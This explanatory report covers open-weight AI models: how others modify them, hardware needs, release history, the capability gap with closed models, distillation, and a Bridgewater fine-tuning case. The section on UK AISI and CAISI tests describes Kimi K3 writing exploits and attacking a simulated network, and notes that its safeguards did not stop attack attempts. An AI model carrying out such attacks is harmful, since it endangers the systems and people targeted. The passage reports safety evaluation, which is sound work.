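# Open-Weight AI Models, Their Modification by Others, and What This Means for Governance

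## What is an open-weight model, and how can others change it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and retrain. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies the lists by one large table of weights after another, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the probabilities fit the training text better. The developer then has files containing the weights and a description of how they fit together, and makes an open-weight release by putting those files online. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. The company says it published the model's weights so that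 people can "make it their own" (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026).

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model as a service. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. Customers can change the instructions they send and filter the output. Some providers will also retrain a model for a customer, but they do this on their own machines and keep the weights.

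### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is mostly wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It names four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without modifications. A programmer with a program's source code can do all four, but someone with only a model's weights can run and change the model without being able to tell from them what data it was trained on or rebuild it.

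The definition requires a developer to provide the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It does not require the data itself, so a developer who cannot share some of the data can still qualify by describing all of it, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

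Hardly any well-known model meets the Open Source Initiative's AI definition, which requires a data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with one. (The ten criteria Mozilla prints next to this finding are from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no data requirement.) Some models do come with data and code, mostly from research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one of them, lists Pythia from the collective EleutherAI and OLMo from the institute Ai2, among others.

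How much the missing parts matter depends on the user's purpose. A company can retrain Inkling to draft its contracts without seeing the original training data, but an auditor needs that data to check whether it contained the answers to a test. Weights alone give most of the freedom to use, modify and share a model, but only part of the freedom to study it.

Access to AI models is better described as a range than as a division between open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels. At the first, nobody outside the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher. The second is staged release, in which the developer widens access over time. The third is hosted access through a website or app. The fourth is access through a programming interface, which lets customers build products on the model and sometimes fine-tune it. The fifth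 is downloadable models, including most of what people now call open-weight models. The sixth is full openness, with every component public, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers developed together. Solaiman argues that each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but makes the risks harder to control.

Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe how much access people have at a given moment. A staged release can end at any of those levels. Models within the downloadable level also vary considerably. Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, and Lambert uses them as the main example of a model partway between open-weight and open-source.

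### What a modification changes

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them in several ways. These methods differ in how many weights they change and what they require.

Full fine-tuning continues a model's original training with new material and can change every weight. The downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies or builds on a model that someone else trained, collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the right answer was according to the model, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. This produces a complete new set of files, as large as the old one. The model may get worse at things the new examples do not cover, because nothing keeps the weights close to their old values.

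A low-rank adapter does the same job with far fewer trained numbers. It leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to add to them. Take one table of weights, a matrix *W*. The adapted matrix is

W' = W + BA

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. An incoming list of 4,096 numbers passes through *W* as before. It also passes through *A*, which squeezes it down to 16 numbers, and then through *B*, which expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the model adds the two results together. *B* usually starts out as all zeros, so at the beginning of training the adapter has no effect.

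With this saving comes a restriction, because the correction can work only through those 16 intermediate numbers, whereas full fine-tuning could change the matrix in any way. A higher rank loosens the restriction but requires training more numbers (524,288 at rank 64, or about 3%). A small correction in the right place, repeated in every layer, can change the model's behaviour a great deal, so the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how much the behaviour can change. Adapters are also easy to share separately, since the file is tiny next to the model. Anyone who has both can add *BA* into *W* permanently, after which the model has the same form as any other.

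Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts at a task, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses written example answers. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Someone has to build the grader, and the model will learn whatever the grader rewards. For a later model, Inkling 2 Small, the developer used hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), many of these tasks had a grader that assessed both how the model approached the problem and whether its code passed the tests. Reinforcement learning can update all the weights or only an adapter.

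Further reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially within weeks. The French company Mistral gave its model Mistral Large 4 three more weeks of it between a preview and the release of the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by Mistral's own figures, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work done through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. When Amazon (2026) ran the same benchmark to compare Mistral Large 4 with its own model, it got 30.1%. This makes the size of the gain uncertain but does not rule it out, because the set-ups probably differed and Amazon also measured a lower score than Mistral did for GLM-5.3, a rival Chinese model. Mistral did this training itself, but now that the weights are public, a downstream developer with enough computing power could train the model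 further in a similar way.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights less precisely to save memory, without further training. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At 4 bits, a weight can take one of at most sixteen values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a small block of neighbouring weights. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and the model usually behaves much as before, though anyone relying on it has to check.

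Merging combines existing models into one. If one person has fine-tuned a base model for medicine and another has fine-tuned the same model for Portuguese, a third can average the two models' weights or add both sets of changes to the base model. This requires no training data and very little computing. Merging works only when the models share an architecture, and in practice mostly when they were derived from the same base model. Even then, the merged model can be worse than either of the models it combines.

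People combine these methods. A derivative on a download site may be a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models, in which case four or five parties have contributed to it.

### Who has the hardware

Permission to modify a model is of little use to someone without the hardware to load it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory (the memory on the specialized processors that do AI calculations) as the requirement for running the model at 16-bit precision. Its 975 billion weights take up two bytes each, or 1.95 terabytes in total. Eight of Nvidia's B300 processors are enough, or sixteen of the older H200s. The company also publishes a version quantized to 4 bits, which needs at least 600 gigabytes, or four B300s, still far more than the 16 to 32 gigabytes in a good gaming computer.

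Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each word fragment it processes. Each fragment goes through 6 of 256 specialized blocks, called experts, plus two that are always on. This uses only 41 billion of the model's 975 billion weights, so running it takes less computation than its size suggests. But all 975 billion have to be in memory, because the next fragment may need any of the other experts.

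Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common recipe for full fine-tuning uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the program must also store the direction in which to change each weight and several running records. That is eight times the memory needed to run the model at 16 bits, or nearly 16 terabytes for Inkling. Training an adapter requires this extra data only for the adapter's own few numbers, so the hardware needed is much closer to what running the model requires.

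Small models need much less memory. A model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a hobbyist can train an adapter for it on one gaming card. Full fine-tuning would take around 128 gigabytes, which means renting a couple of data-centre processors. Some models called small are still large, however. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presents a model with performance comparable to Inkling's at about a quarter of the size, which is still 276 billion weights, or some 550 gigabytes at 16 bits.

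How easily others can run a model depends on their chips as well as their memory. Amazon optimized Ergo for its own processors, and it was unclear how easily others could initially run it, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Huawei had announced support on its Ascend chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

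Individuals can modify small models at home, while modifying the largest is practical only for companies, governments and well-equipped universities, or for people willing to rent hardware. Smaller models are generally less capable. Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top model on a widely used index of model ability, and the best that fits on one GPU scored twenty-three points below it. Renting lets people pay for hours on a cluster instead of buying one, and some services, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, manage the machines for the customer.

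### Three facts about downloaded weights

Most of the dispute over open weights goes back to three properties of a file that other people have copied.

A developer cannot undo a release. It can remove the files from Hugging Face, the site where most developers post them, but existing copies still work and anyone who has one can upload it again. Thinking Machines Lab favours openness, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* states that "release is irreversible". Weights can also leak before a developer publishes them. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked twelve days after the company offered it as a hosted service. An old release becomes less important as stronger models overtake it, but people may also become able to do more with it, because later training methods and data will work on the old weights too. Tests before release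 can only measure what was possible at the time.

The developer also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. A company that hosts a model can keep records, look for signs of misuse and cut off a customer. Someone who downloads the weights can run them on their own machine without anyone monitoring them, and can also switch off any content filter that came with the model. Solaiman therefore called downloadable models difficult to track. However, many people use open-weight models through hosting companies and never download anything. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, were open-weight. In those cases somebody could watch for misuse, though often not the developer.

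Finally, a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who adopt it. When the provider of a closed model corrects a fault, it replaces the model on its servers, and every customer gets the new version, even those who preferred the old one. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which leaves existing copies and derivatives unchanged. Derivatives also take more work to update. An adapter, for example, contains corrections to one particular set of weights, so whoever made it will generally have to retrain it for the next set.

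### From GPT-2 to December 2026

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the risks. It did not release the weights of the next model, GPT-3. Meta's LLaMA revived interest in downloadable models in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made many people aware of how strong Chinese downloadable models had become. OpenAI returned to open weights that August with gpt-oss.

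| Release | Model | Developer | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | up to 1.5 billion |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | up to 65 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | up to about 120 billion |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion |
| July 2026 | Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion |
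| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1 trillion |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion |
| November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 594 billion |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion |

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of 3 December 2026, and Ergo, released two days earlier, first among American open-weight models.

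Several of the newest models were available as a service before their weights were released, a staged approach like GPT-2's but faster. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) quoted the promise that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and Moonshot published the weights on time. Mistral waited three weeks, which it used for customer feedback and more training. Thinking Machines Lab planned to wait about one week with Inkling 2 Small to finish outside safety testing. Solaiman (2023) wrote that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

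## How far do open models trail the strongest closed ones?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed models available to the public. The estimates differ partly because the tests cover different kinds of work and partly because analysts convert scores into months in different ways.

### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Any one benchmark is narrow, so analysts combine many into an index. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version, and a Progress Index for comparing models over time. The research group Epoch AI produces its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, by fitting a statistical model to many benchmarks at once. In simplified form, the model is

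score = σ(a(C − D))

where *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores together, which puts two AI models on one scale even if they took different tests. The unit means nothing by itself, but about eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) from its GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

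The simplest way to turn a score into months is to look up when a closed model first reached it:

lag = open model's release date − first date a closed model reached the same score

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag measures the time since closed models passed GLM-5.2's level, so it would have been the same if Fable 5 had scored 70.

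Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the same data gave a lag of six months.

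Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Its uncertainty range was 148.4 to 159.3, so under the looser rule it can count as level with closed models that scored somewhat higher. The four-month figure is therefore a generous reading of Epoch's data.

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks instead. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. The closed models' horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag is

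log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 0.80 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla adds that for tasks under eight hours "either model does the job". This is too strong, because a model fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. Mozilla's upper figure of about twelve hours is also out of date as a limit on closed models. It is the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

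### Is the gap closing?

Hugging Face published its survey *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) on 30 November 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), the survey puts leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. The figure comes from AI World, a ranking that combines several measures.

The two newest releases fall at either end of the usual range. Raschka used the Progress Index to measure how far each model lagged on the day its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Ergo, released on 1 December, scored 323, which put it 175 days behind Claude Fable 5. By 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. On that date the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood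 at 368.

The lag grew from 64 to 93 days because of how it is measured. It increases by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, then it drops. An estimate made on release day measures the gap near its smallest, while Epoch's daily average includes the waiting time between releases, which is one reason to expect release-day figures to be lower.

There is no clear sign that the overall gap is closing. Raschka put the lag on release day at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. Mozilla's trends, however, suggest that the gap is closing, with the open models' time horizon doubling every 3.9 months. If its trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would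 catch up in about eleven months.

But such projections have a poor record. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through one index and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The company was partly joking, and warned that a single benchmark might not give the whole picture. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

### Where the gap is wide

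The gap varies widely by type of work, which an average doesn't show. Open models match or nearly match the strongest closed ones at building websites and at many coding tasks. Kimi K3 entered in first place on the Frontend Code Arena, where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. The gap is much wider on scientific work and on finding information in very long documents.

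| Work | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3: 88.3 | Sol: 88.8 | Mozilla |
| Software engineering | DeepSWE | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 69% | Claude Fable 5: 70%; best model: 74% | 凤凰网 |
| Software engineering | FrontierSWE | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 | Mozilla |
| Finding several facts in a text of a million word fragments | Multi-needle retrieval | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% | Mozilla |
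| Scientific computing tasks | Terminal-Bench-Science | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% | 凤凰网 |

The long-document row compares only two models, so part of the difference may be specific to DeepSeek V4-Pro. The science result is stronger evidence of a general gap, because most of the open models in that test scored below 10%.

Closed models also lead in expert knowledge work. On GDPval-AA v2, which uses expert grading of professional tasks, Mozilla lists the closed model Claude Fable 5 as 92 Elo points ahead of the open model Kimi K3. Elo is a rating system from chess that uses the difference between two ratings to predict the result of a match. On the usual scale, a 92-point lead means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time and Kimi K3's about 37%.

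Open models also trail closed ones in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the group's findings, lists a lag of about seven months on a test using photographs of furniture assembly.

Open models are also less clearly cheaper than they used to be. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41, for almost the same success rate. But buyers can also choose smaller closed models. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the strongest model at each budget from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost. An open-weight model was strongest at 41% of those budgets in June but only 3% by the end of October. These percentages depend on Village's own capability score, and they reflect only the price of running a model, not the value of being able to modify it.

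### The government tests of Kimi K3

Governments have concentrated on cyber capabilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" but ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader.

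The first test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. It awards credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

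In the second test, a model attacks a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this one success shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it access.

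The two institutes also placed models on a common scale of cyber ability, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's position on this scale is uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

The testers turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Customers use these models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap may therefore be smaller in practice than in the tests for someone with bad intentions and ordinary access.

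This result can look inconsistent with UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, which put open models only four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

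The two findings are compatible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. An open model could therefore match the closed models of February and still be far below those of July. A lag in months measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now reached, which helps defenders plan ahead, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the newest closed models are.

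Later work suggests the gap in cyber ability has stayed wider than the gap in general ability. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its index. An earlier study applied the task-length method to hacking, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take people. It found that GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months, according to 4o4 AI, which relays a summary by the newsletter writer Jack Clark.

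### What the measures miss

Developers run many of the tests themselves. Mozilla describes the sources for its comparison of strengths and weaknesses as "mostly vendor-run", and they include Moonshot AI's own figures for Kimi K3. A developer can choose the set-up that suits its model best, and Amazon's much lower result for Mistral Large 4 shows how much results can differ between set-ups.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and considers it plausible that open-weight developers optimize harder for the public ones. If so, an index built mostly on public benchmarks understates the gap.

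Stronger closed models that outsiders cannot test also make the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. Raschka counts Ergo's lag from Fable 5's release, so including models that Anthropic had at the time but did not sell might add a couple of months. Public scores can also understate a closed model's ability. Mozilla notes that the index scored Fable 5 with its fallbacks, so another model answered some of the requests.

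UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not look for the set-up that would get the most out of each one. That would make the measured gap too large, but this error seems smaller than the ones that make it too small. The true gap between the models that exist in closed laboratories and those anyone can download is therefore probably larger than four months, though the available data can't show by how much.

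### Why there is a gap, and why it is small

Differences in computing power partly explain the gap. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, about one eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 nonetheless came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Larger training runs help closed developers reach a level of capability first, but matching that level later takes much less computing power.

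Developers use revenue to pay for computing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. They attribute much of it to coding and agentic work, and argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the same tasks. A developer that publishes its weights has trouble charging as much, because another company may be able to host the same model for less. The list price of GLM-5.2 was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

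Part of the gap exists because some companies that release open-weight models choose to keep their stronger models closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. Meta published the weights of the 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer but offered its stronger Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open-weight releases, has kept several of its larger models closed.

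Published research keeps the gap small because a team that knows a method works, and roughly how, can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it. Open weights add to this shared knowledge because researchers can study the models' internals. At the most recent meetings of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网. Closed developers can read those papers too, but developers who are behind benefit most.

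### How much does distillation contribute?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, such as programming problems, and collects the answers. It throws out those that fail a check and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. The new model gets worked solutions that it might otherwise have found only through long trial and error. The developer needs only the access that any customer has, but it can't copy anything the provider hides from customers.

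People disagree about how much of the Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The size of the lag does not show whether developers of open models distil closed ones or work independently. Distillation would produce a delay of some months, because developers cannot distil a model until they have access to it, but independent work by a team with less computing power would also produce such a delay. The low training cost of Kimi K2.5 fits both explanations.

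Cyber ability might be a better test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits. This makes sense if closed models refuse most requests for exploits, because there would be few answers to copy. But Moonshot AI may have spent less effort on hacking, or the hardest exploits may need abilities that open models lack for other reasons.

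The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. Moonshot AI offered the model as a service on 23 October, only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. To distill from Fable 5.1, the company would have had to collect its outputs, train on them and test the result in that time. This is possible for a last round of fine-tuning, but most of the model's ability must have come from earlier work. That work could have included distillation from older, weaker closed models, but then something else, such as reinforcement learning on its own attempts, had to bring Kimi up to Fable 5.1's level.

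Ergo's longer lag offers some support to the other side, if Amazon was less willing than Chinese companies to train on competitors' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and they can sue an American company more easily than a Chinese one. But Ergo is only one model, and it is Amazon's first with open weights. Better evidence would have to come from the training data, which developers rarely describe in full.

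## When does a weaker model that can be retrained beat a stronger one that cannot?

A fine-tuned open-weight model can beat a stronger closed one on a narrow task when its developer has many reliable examples of right answers. The advantage is likely to be greatest when experts can recognize a right answer but can't fully explain in a prompt what makes it right. Whether retraining is worth the money depends mostly on how heavily the customer uses the model and how soon a better general model appears.

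### Inkling and Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying. The company wrote in its announcement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but recommended it as a base for customization because it accepts text, images and audio, lets users adjust how long it thinks, and is available on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service.

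The table shows some of the scores the company published, next to the best open and closed rivals in the same comparison.

| Test | Inkling | Best other open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, text only) | 29.7% | GLM-5.2: 40.1% | Claude Fable 5: 53.3% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 80.6% | Claude Fable 5: 95.0% |
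| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | GLM-5.2: 82.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 89.5% |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA v2, Elo points) | 1238 | GLM-5.2: 1514 | Claude Fable 5: 1760 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 57.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.3% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 79.8% | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 81.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.1% |
| Spoken questions (VoiceBench) | 91.4% | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni: 89.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.3% |

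At least one open rival beat Inkling on every text or image capability test in the Thinking Machines Lab model card. Willison thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open models, which is fair for Kimi K2.5 but generous for GLM-5.2. Inkling's clearest strength among open models is audio.

These scores matter to customers choosing a base model because Tinker also offers GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). A customer who works only with text could start from one that is stronger than Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab suggested that Inkling learns quickly from fine-tuning, but its announcement contained little direct evidence. In one demonstration, Inkling wrote and ran a job to train itself never to use the letter "e", which took about 27 minutes. This shows that a simple fine-tuning job takes little work, but not that Inkling learns better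 than its rivals.

*Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab does not aim to make money from Inkling itself. The company's revenue comes from Tinker. Tinker customers write a training program that stays on their own computer and sends requests to Thinking Machines Lab's processors to generate text, calculate how the weights should change, update them and save the result. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026) points out that customers own the model they make but also carry the safety risk. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* describes the strategy as a bet that companies care more about having a model they can adapt than about having the smartest general one. It adds that the company may not release its later models openly.

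### Does local knowledge have to be in the weights?

A week before the release, Thinking Machines Lab explained in *The Future Worth Building Is Human* why it expects customized models to do well. The company argues that the knowledge used in work is scattered among the people who do it. A chef inventing a recipe or a shopkeeper setting out a display has know-how that outsiders cannot easily see, that changes with experience and that differs from one shop to the next.

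Thinking Machines Lab's argument draws on two older works. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because no planner can gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can recognize a face without being able to say how. The lab concludes that a few companies training AI centrally will have the same problem as Hayek's planners. It makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden.

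Useful knowledge is dispersed, but that doesn't mean it has to be in a model's weights. Hayek's argument is mainly about who should make decisions. A shopkeeper who types today's stock into a closed model and asks for advice is still using local knowledge and still making the decision. The company also describes this knowledge as "fleeting", which is a reason not to put it in the weights. Software can add the current price list to a prompt in seconds, whereas a model trained on last month's prices would need retraining.

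Polanyi's point supports fine-tuning better. If experts cannot state the rule they follow, they cannot write it in a prompt, but they can still label examples. Fine-tuning on those labels doesn't require anyone to state the rule. However, a customer can also put labelled examples in a prompt, so only tests can show whether training teaches the task better. (The company argues separately that users' values must be in the weights because prompts change only a model's surface behaviour.)

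### The Bridgewater project

Thinking Machines Lab's main evidence is a project by the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, a Tinker customer. The lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes how five Bridgewater researchers tested models on six routine tasks. In three, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for instance whether a central bank's statement signals where interest rates are heading. In the other three, it separates new analysis from standard text repeated in every issue. The tasks involve sorting and trimming documents, not deciding what to buy, although news reports call this financial reasoning. A model's accuracy is the share of documents on which it agrees with Bridgewater's investors.

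Closed models averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt simply stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and redefined some of the tasks, which raised accuracy to the mid-70s. Automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best closed model reached 78.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

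The researchers chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B as their base model, which scored 44.8% before training. They first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong, so they trained a model on those labels and had it answer the same examples. Where its answer differed from the label, either the label was wrong or the example was hard, and the researchers sent only those examples to Bridgewater's experts.

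Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy to 73.5%, still below GPT-5.5. The researchers then made three main changes. They alternated between the six tasks, giving each batch of training examples to a single task. They used a different formula to limit how strongly unusual attempts could shift the weights. They also penalized the model for drifting away from a "teacher", which was the best earlier version of the model itself:

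r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

Here *p* is the probability each version assigns to the words in the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if it had achieved the best score so far on a separate validation set.

The final model reached 84.7% accuracy, making 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, and cost 13.8 times less to run per task. But its higher accuracy depended on the training recipe. When the researchers left out any one of the three main changes, accuracy fell to between 72% and 75%. A team with the same data and an ordinary recipe would have done better with GPT-5.5 and a good prompt.

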